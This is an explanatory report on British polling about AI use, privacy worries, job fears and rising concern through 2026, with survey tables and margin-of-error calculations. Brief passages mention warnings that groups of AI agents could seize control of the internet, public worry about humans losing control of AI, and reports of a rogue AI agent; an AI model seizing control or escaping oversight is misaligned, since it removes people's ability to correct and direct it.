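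These figures are easier to compare with Verian's if we estimate what share of the workers who saw AI as a risk used it weekly. About 23% of all workers used AI weekly in their jobs, and nearly half had not used it at all. Suppose that 48% had not used it, and that the share of occasional users who saw a risk was halfway between the shares for weekly users and non-users. Then only about 13% of the workers who saw AI as a risk would be weekly users, compared with 23% of all workers.

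Both results can be right because the questions differ. Verian asked how concerned people were about one harm, while the Tony Blair Institute asked whether they saw AI overall as a risk or an opportunity. A teacher who plans her lessons with Copilot may be very concerned that her pupils can no longer write without it, and still think AI will do more good than harm. She would be one of Verian's worried users, but not one of the 26%. The institute also compared the two extremes and left out occasional users, which makes the gap look wider.

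After allowing for age, education, gender, income, occupation and ethnicity, the institute found that people who used AI at least weekly were still 20% more likely than others to see it as an opportunity for society. It describes the relationship as potentially circular, like the link between use and trust.

Among people aged 55 and over, the most common barrier to using generative AI was lack of interest. Younger people, who use it far more, were more likely to name distrust of its content and ethical concerns. Many non-users are uninterested in AI rather than afraid of it, and some of the heaviest users have strong objections to it. This helps to explain why people who are very concerned about AI use it about as much as everyone else.

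### The privacy paradox

Researchers noticed a similar pattern long before chatbots. People who say they value their privacy often give their data away readily, which researchers call the privacy paradox. In the 2007 study that made the term well known, Patricia Norberg, Daniel Horne and David Horne asked students which personal details they would be willing to give a company. Weeks later a market researcher asked the students for those details, and they revealed more than they had said they would.

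In *The Digital Privacy Paradox* (2017), Susan Athey, Christian Catalini and Catherine Tucker asked undergraduates at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for their friends' email addresses and offered some of them a free pizza in return. The pizza made students more likely to hand over genuine addresses, including students who had said they cared about privacy. The result is slightly weaker evidence of inconsistency than it seems, because the students were giving away their friends' privacy rather than their own.

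The legal scholar Daniel Solove argues in *The Myth of the Privacy Paradox* (2021) that people can value privacy and still give away personal data without contradicting themselves. Their stated view is about privacy in general, but when they hand over an email address they are judging one risk in one situation, and they may reasonably think it small. Solove also points out that nobody can manage their privacy with hundreds of companies at once, so leaving a setting unchanged doesn't show that a person doesn't care.

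A survey of British chatbot users supports him on the first point. Malki, Polamarasetty and colleagues (2025), in *Hoovered up as a data point*, questioned 211 people who used a chatbot at least monthly. Only 15 of them (7%) had opted out of letting the company train its models on their chats. Although 77% of people told the ONS that AI could lead to the use of their personal data without consent, 74% of the chatbot users were only slightly or not at all concerned about training. Most of them, then, had not opted out of something that worried them little. They worried much more about a cyberattack exposing their chats (63% quite or very concerned) and about companies selling predictions of their financial behaviour to credit agencies (59%). Opting out of training would not prevent a cyberattack, because the company would still store the chats.

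The sample was small, and 71% had a degree, so the percentages may not hold for all British users. Pollsters can still learn from the study that a person's "privacy concerns" may be about theft or profiling, and that whether their behaviour contradicts those concerns depends on which of these worries them.

American users also seem to distinguish between telling a chatbot something and letting the company pass it on. Tran, Lu and colleagues surveyed 300 ChatGPT users for *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025), and 82% rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive. Even so, 47% had discussed their health with ChatGPT, 35% their finances and 13% legal matters.

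The researchers then showed each person 30 short scenarios in which someone shared their ChatGPT conversations, and collected 9,000 judgements of how appropriate the sharing was. The scenarios varied in who received the conversations, where, for what purpose and under what safeguards. People minded less if they had consented, or if the company had made the chats anonymous or removed personal details. It made no detectable difference whether the chats went to a hospital or a big technology company, or whether they were used for research or advertising.

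Someone who tells ChatGPT about a diagnosis and objects to the company sharing it is therefore no more inconsistent than a patient who tells a doctor and expects the doctor to keep it private. Unlike that patient, though, these users doubted on average that their conversations would stay private, and they still talked to ChatGPT about their health.

### Weighing benefits against risks

One explanation, which researchers call the privacy calculus, is that people weigh what they gain by disclosing something, such as convenience or better advice, against what they might lose, and disclose it if the gain seems larger. With a chatbot, the gain is immediate but the loss is uncertain. For example, a tenant who pastes in a letter gets a better version within seconds, and the letter may never leak.

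Some of the people surveyed by Malki and colleagues had tried to leave personal details out of their questions but found the answers less useful. One complained that the answers were "too generic". Another said that users give up privacy in exchange for convenient information.

But people don't accept every bargain. Tran and colleagues asked respondents whether they would give a chatbot access to their search history, emails or device in return for more personalised answers, or for a subscription worth $200 a month. On average, they said no. The offers were hypothetical, and a real one might have tempted more of them, as the pizza did.

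The privacy calculus can explain any choice after the fact. If people disclose something, the benefit must have outweighed the risk, and if they refuse, it must not have. To test the theory, researchers have to see whether people behave differently when the risk changes. *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026) comes fairly close to such a test. In this study, women who had asked chatbots about sexual and reproductive health were generally willing to accept the privacy risks for the benefits, but they were reluctant to ask about abortion, particularly in states that restrict it. Asking about abortion takes no more effort than asking about contraception, but in those states it could be much more dangerous if the authorities saw the question.

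Many people weigh the risks and benefits of AI without knowing some of the relevant facts. In the British survey, 40% had already heard that a chatbot company's staff might read users' chats, and 29% knew that they could opt out of training. Over a third (36%) wrongly thought that opting out would also remove what a model had already learned from their data, and 43% expected that deleting their chats would make the model lose what it had learned from them, either immediately or within days. Deleting chats was the most common precaution, taken by 31%, so some people are probably less protected than they think.

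A chatbot's apparent empathy can also affect how people weigh the risks. In *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* (2026), almost all participants reported sharing more when a chatbot seemed empathetic, and most had done nothing to protect their privacy in such conversations. One had talked to a chatbot at length about grieving for their father. Few people in that position probably weigh the risk of a data breach before each message.

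### Resignation

Other people see no point in holding back because they think companies will get their data anyway. One British user told Malki and colleagues that people who avoid chatbots are "still hoovered up as a data point". Another justified sharing information by saying it was already all over the internet. This is partly true, since developers train their models on public web pages, but a new message about a failing marriage is different from an old forum post.

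Resignation can look like indifference. *From Neglect to Resignation* (2026) followed 31 Chinese smartphone users for ten years. At first they accepted apps' requests for data as necessary for the apps to work. They became more watchful once they noticed apps tracking their behaviour, and gave up when AI began to infer things about them from data collected across many services. The paper describes the participants' final state as exhaustion. The study shows how resignation can develop, but it can't show how common resignation is in Britain, because it had few participants and China has different laws and companies.

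The British evidence suggests that only a minority of people are outright resigned. Malki and colleagues asked people about the challenges of protecting their privacy. Of the 151 who gave a usable answer in their own words, 14 expressed cynicism or distrust towards the companies, and for some of them this was a reason to be more careful. More people may feel resigned but not have mentioned it.

Resignation may also lower the level of worry that pollsters record. Which? found that people's reasons for not being concerned about data security and businesses' use of data and AI included apathy or resignation, trust in institutions, and confidence in their own precautions. Someone who has given up on privacy may therefore tell a pollster that they aren't worried, and so not be counted among the worried users.

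### Pressure from work, software and other people

Some people may use AI because they have to, but only about 8% of British workers used AI tools that their employer required in March 2026. Even if all of them disliked AI, they could account for only a small part of the half of adults who use it weekly. Informal pressure is harder to measure. For example, a manager who never mentions AI may still expect a report by lunchtime because a colleague produced one that quickly with Copilot.

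AI built into search engines and other software also reaches people who never asked for it, but this explains exposure to AI better than it explains reported use. YouGov's *Public adoption, sentiment, feelings and regulatory demands on AI* warns that many people may not know when they are using AI, and that respondents may report only the use they intended. Someone who doesn't notice the AI in their search engine won't report using it, and can hardly be using it despite their worries.

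People also feel pressure to use AI because others do. *The Imminent Burst*, an article in the King's College London student newspaper Roar News, quotes a respondent who doubted that anyone could now get away without using AI and added, "although I use it every day I really wish it wasn't a thing".

Economists have found the same combination among users of social media. Brookings (2026), an American think tank, summarises an experiment in which Leonardo Bursztyn, Benjamin Handel and two colleagues measured how much US college students would pay for access to TikTok and Instagram. Almost all the users were willing to pay, yet many wished that the platforms didn't exist. The economists call this a "product market trap", in which each student wants to be where their friends are, but many would be happier if everyone left.

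Generative AI could trap people in a similar way. A student who dislikes ChatGPT may still use it because she expects her classmates to polish their essays with it. She might get lower marks if she gave it up alone, but nobody would fall behind if the whole class gave it up. That would fit TechRadar's report that most 18- to 24-year-olds want to be rid of generative AI, with only 27% saying they would keep it.

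The young adults who want rid of AI may be mainly those who rarely use it, so their answers don't prove that users are caught in a trap. Researchers could test this by adapting the social media experiment. They could ask students how much money they would want for giving up chatbots for a term, and then how much they would want if everyone on their course had to do the same. If many would pay to have everyone stop, that would show that the trap exists.

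### Worrying about society rather than oneself

Many of the things people fear about AI would happen whether or not they used it themselves. The most common concerns in Verian's survey were people using AI irresponsibly (75%) and AI spreading misinformation (74%). Someone who stopped asking ChatGPT how long to roast a chicken would not reduce the number of fake videos.

People are also gloomier about what AI will do to the country than about what it will do to them. The Tony Blair Institute found that 39% of adults saw AI mainly as a risk to the economy and 20% mainly as an opportunity, while 59% saw it as a risk to national security. Opinions on AI's personal effects were much more evenly balanced. Among people aged 45 to 54, for example, 29% saw it mainly as a risk to themselves and 27% mainly as an opportunity. King's College London's *One in five Britons think AI will create civil unrest,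 study finds* reports that fear of AI's effect on jobs and society is widespread, but that people are somewhat less concerned about their own jobs.

Verian found that people who are very concerned about dependence use AI as much as everyone else. Probably the best explanation is that the question asked about "people becoming dependent on AI", and many respondents may have been thinking of other people, such as their children.

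This explanation works less well for privacy, one of the two concerns YouGov singles out, because a person who stops telling a chatbot about their health does reduce the information a company holds about them. The question here is whether worried users change what they type.

### Careful use

In *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, Grosse and Ebert (2025) surveyed 906 British adults who used a chatbot at least weekly in the summer of 2024. Respondents described what they did with sensitive information, such as names, before sending a message.

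| | At work | In leisure time |
|---|---|---|
| Don't use chatbots with sensitive information | 29% | 37% |
| Always remove or change it | 22% | 13% |
| Sometimes do | 20% | 13% |
| Rarely do | 10% | 12% |
| Never do | 19% | 26% |

By their own account, about half of the users were always careful, and between a fifth and a quarter never removed anything. They were probably less careful than they reported. As Grosse and Ebert point out, someone who asks a chatbot for help with depression may not realise that the question itself is sensitive.

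The study offers limited evidence that worry makes people careful. At work, one of its measures of concern predicted who removed sensitive details very often or always. In leisure time, none of the factors it measured did, including concern, age and education. One possible reason is that an office worker can delete a client's name, and may be required to, while a person describing his own symptoms can't remove them without making the question pointless.

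Users also protect some kinds of information much more than others. Malki and colleagues asked people how willing they would be to share various details with a chatbot if the details were relevant to their task.

| Type of information | Not at all willing to share it |
|---|---|
| Banking details | 93% |
| Personal photos | 70% |
| Contact details that identify them | 66% |
| Credit score | 51% |
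| Content from work | 48% |
| Personal life and relationships | 33% |
| Budget and purchases | 28% |
| Health and medical history | 21% |
| Religion or political views | 17% |
| Sexual orientation | 14% |

The details these users were most willing to share include their health, religion and sexual orientation, which are all special category data. They were most protective of details a thief could use, which is consistent with their fearing cyberattacks more than AI training. Users who are careful by their own standards can therefore still tell a company a great deal about themselves.

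Careful use is therefore only part of the explanation. Withholding their bank details lets people keep using AI, but it doesn't protect most of what they might regret sharing.

### Cutting back

People can also respond to their worries by using AI less. In June 2026 the polling company Deltapoll surveyed 2,055 UK adults for King's College London and Responsible AI UK, a research programme. According to King's College London, 42% said they deliberately limited how much they used AI, and 70% thought it would be difficult or impossible to avoid exposure to it even if they wanted to.

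A person can decide never to open ChatGPT but can't easily stop a bank from using AI to check her payments, or a colleague from using it to write her an email. The second figure therefore does not mean that 70% feel forced to use chatbots. The researchers conclude from the figure that consent to AI means little if people have no practical way to refuse.

The most common reason for limiting use was concern about data privacy, security and compliance (29%), followed by a preference for current ways of working (22%). If these are percentages of the people who limit their use, about 12% of all adults limit it for the first reason. Because that answer mentions compliance, it may also include people who are following their employer's rules rather than acting on their own worries.

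Lack of ability doesn't seem to be the main reason people limit their use of AI. *AI: the growing UK pushback* (Devlin, Stilgoe and colleagues, 2026) reports that Generation Z were the most likely to use AI regularly and were overwhelmingly confident in their ability to use it, yet were also more likely to limit their use. Roar News, however, reports that people commonly reject AI because it doesn't do what they want or because they don't know how to write good prompts. Both could be true of different people, such as a confident 20-year-old who limits their use of ChatGPT and a 70-year-old who tried it once without success.

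The 42% who limit their use may include people who don't use AI at all, so the study does not necessarily contradict YouGov's statement that concern does not appear to be stopping regular use. With 42% limiting their use and 50% using AI weekly, the two groups need not overlap. In the ONS survey from the same month, however, only a third of adults had not knowingly used AI in the past year. Even if all of them said that they deliberately limited their use, at least 9% of adults would both use AI and limit it. The true figure is probably a good deal higher, because many non-users are not interested in AI and have nothing to limit.

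The number of weekly users doesn't measure this kind of restraint. Someone who cuts down from thirty questions a week to three is still a weekly user, and so is someone who asks about recipes but has stopped asking about her health. YouGov's summary and the King's study are therefore compatible if "stopping" means giving up regular use.

YouGov's findings that Britons worry about AI and that half use it every week conflict only if readers take them to mean that worry makes no difference. To check that, a pollster would need to know how much people would use AI if they weren't worried, and there are signs that some would use it more. In the summer of 2025, 38% of adults told the Tony Blair Institute that a lack of trust in AI's content was a barrier to using it, and 32% named data privacy. Some of those barriers may be weak, since people can name a drawback without acting on it. A better test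 would be to ask weekly users what they have stopped using AI for, or have never dared to ask it, and then see whether they start once the company offers stronger protection.

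## Is the worry growing?

Britons are more worried about AI than they were in 2023, and most of the increase seems to have come since the summer of 2024. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* (September 2026) reports a rise in its headline. The summary gives no percentages but mentions "a series of warnings" about AI that week.

YouGov probably meant the warnings from inside the AI industry around 12 September. According to ABC7's *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that within six to twelve months large groups of AI agents could be able to seize control of the internet if companies did not spend longer on safeguards. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that development should be slower than it could be. Days earlier, two former Anthropic safety researchers publicly complained that AI's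 threat to human existence was getting too little attention.

Worry was already rising before Amodei's warning on 12 September. The day before, Ipsos (2026) reported that 62% of British adults feared that technological progress was "destroying our lives". That was 7 points more than in 2025, about twice the level of 2013, and the highest since Ipsos first asked the question in 1997.

Warnings don't always change opinion either. YouGov's *Public attitudes on artificial intelligence tend to be neutral to pessimistic* compared answers from May and November 2023. Britain was hosting the international AI Safety Summit that November, and the news was full of talk about human extinction, yet the answers had hardly moved since May. In November, 35% of Britons were pessimistic about AI's impact, 35% neutral and 16% optimistic.

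### Why one poll can't show a trend

To show that worry has grown, a pollster has to ask a similar sample the same question twice. Most surveys about AI cover a single point in time, according to an article on American attitudes by Our World in Data, a website that publishes long-run statistics. *What does the public think about AI*, an overview by the research organisation GovAI, warns that results depend heavily on how pollsters frame the question, whom they sample and when they ask.

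YouGov's *Six in ten expect more jobs will be lost to robotics* reported in 2023 that 64% of Britons expected robotics and AI to destroy more jobs than they created. In April 2026, 57% thought AI would eliminate far more jobs than it created and cause widespread unemployment, according to King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026). The 7-point difference doesn't show that fear has fallen, because the 2026 statement was much stronger. Someone who expects a modest loss of jobs would agree with the 2023 statement but not the 2026 one.

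The answer options matter as well. In June 2026, 38% of adults told the ONS that AI had more risks than benefits, while 52% said so in the Deltapoll survey for King's College London. The ONS let people say that the risks and benefits were equal, and 43% did. In the Deltapoll survey, 34% saw more benefits, which leaves 14% for all other answers. Comparing the ONS's 26% from November 2023 with Deltapoll's 52% would make it look as if worry had doubled.

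Pollsters can also ask people whether their views have changed, as YouGov did about trust in December 2025. But people don't remember their old opinions well, and someone who has just read about a rogue AI agent may be too sure that they trusted AI more a year ago.

### What the repeated questions show

The ONS has asked about AI's risks and benefits since November 2023. King's College London compared its June 2026 result with an October 2023 poll. The earlier poll was probably the one in the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation's *International survey of public opinion on AI safety*, for which Deltapoll interviewed 1,090 UK adults. Ipsos runs two international studies that include Britain: Global Trends, which produced the record 62%, and the AI Monitor, which Ipsos' *The British reserve* (2026) describes.

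| Opinion | Source | Earlier | Later | Change in points | Margin of error for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI has more risks than benefits | King's College London | 48% (October 2023) | 52% (June 2026) | +4 | ±3.7 |
| AI has more risks than benefits | ONS | 25% (August 2024) | 38% (June 2026) | +13 | ±3.1 |
| AI will not benefit me | ONS | 20% (August 2025) | 27% (June 2026) | +7 | ±2.9 |
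| AI will benefit me | ONS | 38% (November 2023) | 36% (June 2026) | −2 | ±3.4 |
| AI products have more benefits than drawbacks | Ipsos | 46% (2023) | 38% (2026) | −8 | ±4.3 |
| AI is having a positive impact on the world | Ipsos | 42% (2025) | 35% (2026) | −7 | ±4.3 |
| Technological progress is destroying our lives | Ipsos | 55% (2025) | 62% (2026) | +7 | ±4.3 |

Chance affects both polls in a comparison, so the margin for a change is larger than the margin for either poll alone. For two random samples with results p₁ and p₂ and sizes n₁ and n₂, it is 1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂). With Deltapoll's figures this is

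1.96 × √(0.48 × 0.52/1090 + 0.52 × 0.48/2055) ≈ 0.037, or 3.7 points.

The margins in the other rows assume 1,000 interviews per survey, except for the ONS's June 2026 survey, which had 3,510 respondents. If the other samples were larger than 1,000, their margins would be smaller.

Deltapoll's 4-point rise is only just outside its margin of error and could easily be inside it. The change before rounding could be anything from 3 to 5 points, and if weighting reduced the effective size of each sample by a fifth, the margin would grow to 4.1 points. On its own, this comparison is weak evidence that worry has grown.

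The two polls seem comparable, if the 2023 figure comes from the government survey. The same company ran both, and in both more UK adults saw mainly risks than mainly benefits. But the 2023 survey also asked about cyberattacks, biological weapons and human extinction. If those questions came first, they may have made people gloomier and raised the 2023 figure of 48%, in which case the real rise was larger.

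The ONS figures are much stronger evidence, because the change is about four times its margin of error and the ONS samples people at random. The share who saw more risks than benefits was 26% in November 2023 and 25% in August 2024, then jumped to 38%. Some of the jump came from people making up their minds, as the share answering "don't know" fell from 10% to 5% over the same period. The other 8 points must have come, on balance, from people who would once have said that the benefits equalled or outweighed the risks.

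However, the ONS changed its description of AI between those two surveys. Its examples included self-driving vehicles in June 2026 but not in August 2024, which could have made AI sound more dangerous. In the Ada Lovelace Institute and Alan Turing Institute's *How do people feel about AI* (2023), 72% of people were concerned about driverless cars, a higher share than for almost anything else it covered. But one new example in a list of six is unlikely to explain a 13-point difference, and answers to the ONS question about personal benefit are strong evidence that opinion worsened regardless of the wording. The description stayed the same from August 2025 to June 2026, and the share who disagreed that AI would benefit them still rose from 20% to 27%.

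That share had been 14% in November 2023. It rose by 6 points in the first 21 months and by 7 points in the next 10, which suggests that scepticism is growing faster. The share who expected to benefit fell by only 2 points, well within the margin of error. Most of the shift came from people who neither agreed nor disagreed, whose share fell from 47% to 37%. These are net changes, and some individuals will have moved in other directions, but AI seems to have gained opponents without losing many supporters.

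Support for AI has also fallen in the Ipsos surveys. In 2025, about as many Britons agreed that it was having a positive impact on the world (42%) as disagreed (41%). A year later, 35% agreed and 49% disagreed. People's answers about the world and about themselves may have diverged because someone can get useful recipes from ChatGPT while reading every week about fake videos and hacked companies.

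Concern about particular uses has also grown. In the surveys for the Ada Lovelace and Alan Turing Institutes, the share concerned about AI assessing people's eligibility for welfare rose from 44% in 2022/23 to 59% in 2024/25. Chance can't plausibly explain a 15-point rise. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI* (2025) notes that the earlier survey took place before general-purpose chatbots were widely available. Many respondents to that survey had probably never used generative AI. Later respondents had more experience to draw on, but they may have been reacting to the benefits system rather than to the software.

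### Jobs, fakes and human survival

People worry about more than privacy and trust. In November 2023, YouGov asked Britons what came to mind first when they heard about AI. Half named its effects on everyday life, such as jobs and society, while only 18% named the risk to humanity's survival.

Jobs are still a major worry. In the King's College London survey of April 2026, 69% of workers were worried about the economic impact of job losses from AI, and 22% of the public thought the losses would come fast enough to cause civil unrest. Half thought mass job losses from AI would be worse than a normal recession, because AI would keep improving and take more jobs before workers could recover.

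Far fewer workers (38%) were worried about AI replacing them personally. Graduates (45%) were more worried than other workers (34%), perhaps because AI is better at office work than manual work. The fears have some basis, since 22% of employers in the study said they had already made people redundant or reduced hiring because of AI. That figure doesn't show how many jobs were affected, since an employer that left just one job unfilled because of AI would count.

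YouGov's survey was the first wave of a new series, so it can't show whether fear for jobs is growing. The ONS has tracked concern about employment in general, and the share of adults who called it an important issue facing the country rose from 31% in June 2024 to 41% a year later and 54% in June 2026. AI may have contributed to the rise, but people also worry about employment when the economy is weak, and the ONS question didn't mention AI.

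False information was the most common answer when the ONS asked how AI could harm people's own lives, ahead of personal data. In the Ipsos AI Monitor, 74% of Britons said they did not trust AI's output enough to use it without checking. A careful person can check a chatbot's answer, but not every photo and video in their social media feed. That may be why 85% wanted companies to disclose when a product or service uses AI.

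When YouGov asked directly in December 2025, 75% of adults were at least somewhat concerned that AI could eventually pose a threat to humanity, and 20% were not very or not at all concerned. The 75% is not directly comparable with the 18% who thought of extinction first in 2023, because many people who rarely think about human survival will say they are concerned when a pollster raises it. The 2025 question also didn't specify the threat, which could be anything from killer robots to children who never learn to write. In the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation's 2023 survey, more than half of respondents in nearly all of the nine countries were already worried about humans losing control of AI.

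Concern may have risen since the summer's reports of AI break-ins and the September warnings, but nobody can say by how much without a repeat of the question.

### Britain and other countries

Britain is one of the more anxious countries in the 2026 Ipsos AI Monitor, which covers 32.

| | Britain | Average of 32 countries |
|---|---|---|
| AI products and services make them nervous | 62% | 50% |
| AI products and services excite them | 29% | 51% |
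| AI has profoundly changed their daily life in the past 3–5 years | 35% | 54% |
| Trust companies that use AI to protect their personal data | 37% | 47% |
| Trust AI not to discriminate or show bias | 38% | 55% |
| Use AI tools they don't fully trust | 50% | 63% |
| Fear that AI will replace them in their job within five years | 22% | 35% |

Excitement about AI in Britain fell by 8 points in a year. Ipsos groups Britain with the United States, Canada, Ireland, Australia and New Zealand, which are also more anxious than average. Britons were already cautious in October 2023, when the most common view in Britain, the US, Canada, France, Germany and Japan was that AI had more risks than benefits. In Italy, Singapore and South Korea, the most common view was the opposite.

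Britons are nervous about AI, but surprisingly few fear losing their own job to it. One explanation is that they worry mainly about things other than their own work, as the King's College London figures also suggest. Another is that fewer of them have seen AI change their lives, so they don't expect it to change their jobs.

Comparisons between countries are less reliable than comparisons over time within one country. People in some places are more willing to tell a pollster that they are excited, and a translated word for "nervous" may be stronger or weaker than the English one. Where fewer people are online, internet surveys also tend to reach richer and more educated people, who may be keener on AI. These problems could explain some of the 22-point gap in excitement, though probably not all of it.

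In the Ipsos survey, half of Britons said they use AI tools they don't fully trust. About two-thirds of adults in the ONS survey had knowingly used AI in the past year. If the same is true of the Ipsos sample, around three-quarters of British AI users use tools they don't fully trust. The share of all Britons who do so is lower than in other countries, but this may be because fewer Britons use AI at all rather than because they are more careful.

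### Have use and worry risen together?

AI use has grown over the same years as worry. In Ipsos' *Public attitudes to AI* (2023), 63% of people said they did not use AI at all in their personal lives, and 64% said the same about work. In June 2026, only a third told the ONS that they had not knowingly used it for anything in the past year. The two surveys' questions differ too much to measure the growth, but the Reuters Institute's repeated surveys in six countries, including Britain, leave little doubt that use has risen.

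The Tony Blair Institute found in 2025 that workers who used AI every week were far less likely than non-users to see it as a risk to society. This suggests that using AI does not make people more worried about it, though regular users may have been much less worried to begin with. Bad experiences could still explain some of the increase in worry, since 65% of workers who use AI told King's College London that they had run into problems with what it produced.

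In June 2026, 18% of people aged 30 to 49 had not knowingly used AI in the past year, compared with 66% of those aged 70 and over. Yet the ONS found no difference between age groups in the share who thought AI had more risks than benefits. Using AI may have little effect on that opinion, or something else about age, such as older people being warier of new technology, may cancel out the effect.

Worry and use could also rise together because AI has become more visible. In 2023, 55% of people aged 70 and over told the ONS that they could hardly ever or never recognise when they were using AI. As companies label more of their products "AI", people may notice that they have been using it for years, report more use, and start to think about its risks. Both figures would then rise even if nobody used AI more.

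If users are less worried than non-users, growth in the number of users can't by itself explain the rise in worry. For example, if half of adults used AI in 2024, and 20% of users and 30% of non-users thought it had more risks than benefits, the total would be 25%. If two-thirds of adults then became users, and the level of worry in each group stayed the same, the total would fall to about 23%. In the ONS surveys it rose to 38%, so in this example worry must have grown among users, non-users or both.

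Pollsters could test whether using AI makes people more worried by comparing users with non-users in each wave of a repeated survey. If worry had grown just as much among people who have never used a chatbot, using one could not explain their increase. News reports, fake videos or a redundancy in the family would be more likely causes. Many people have still never used one, and some of them intend to start. In April 2026, 48% of the public told King's College London that they would rather avoid AI, but only 26% disagreed that they would use it in the future.
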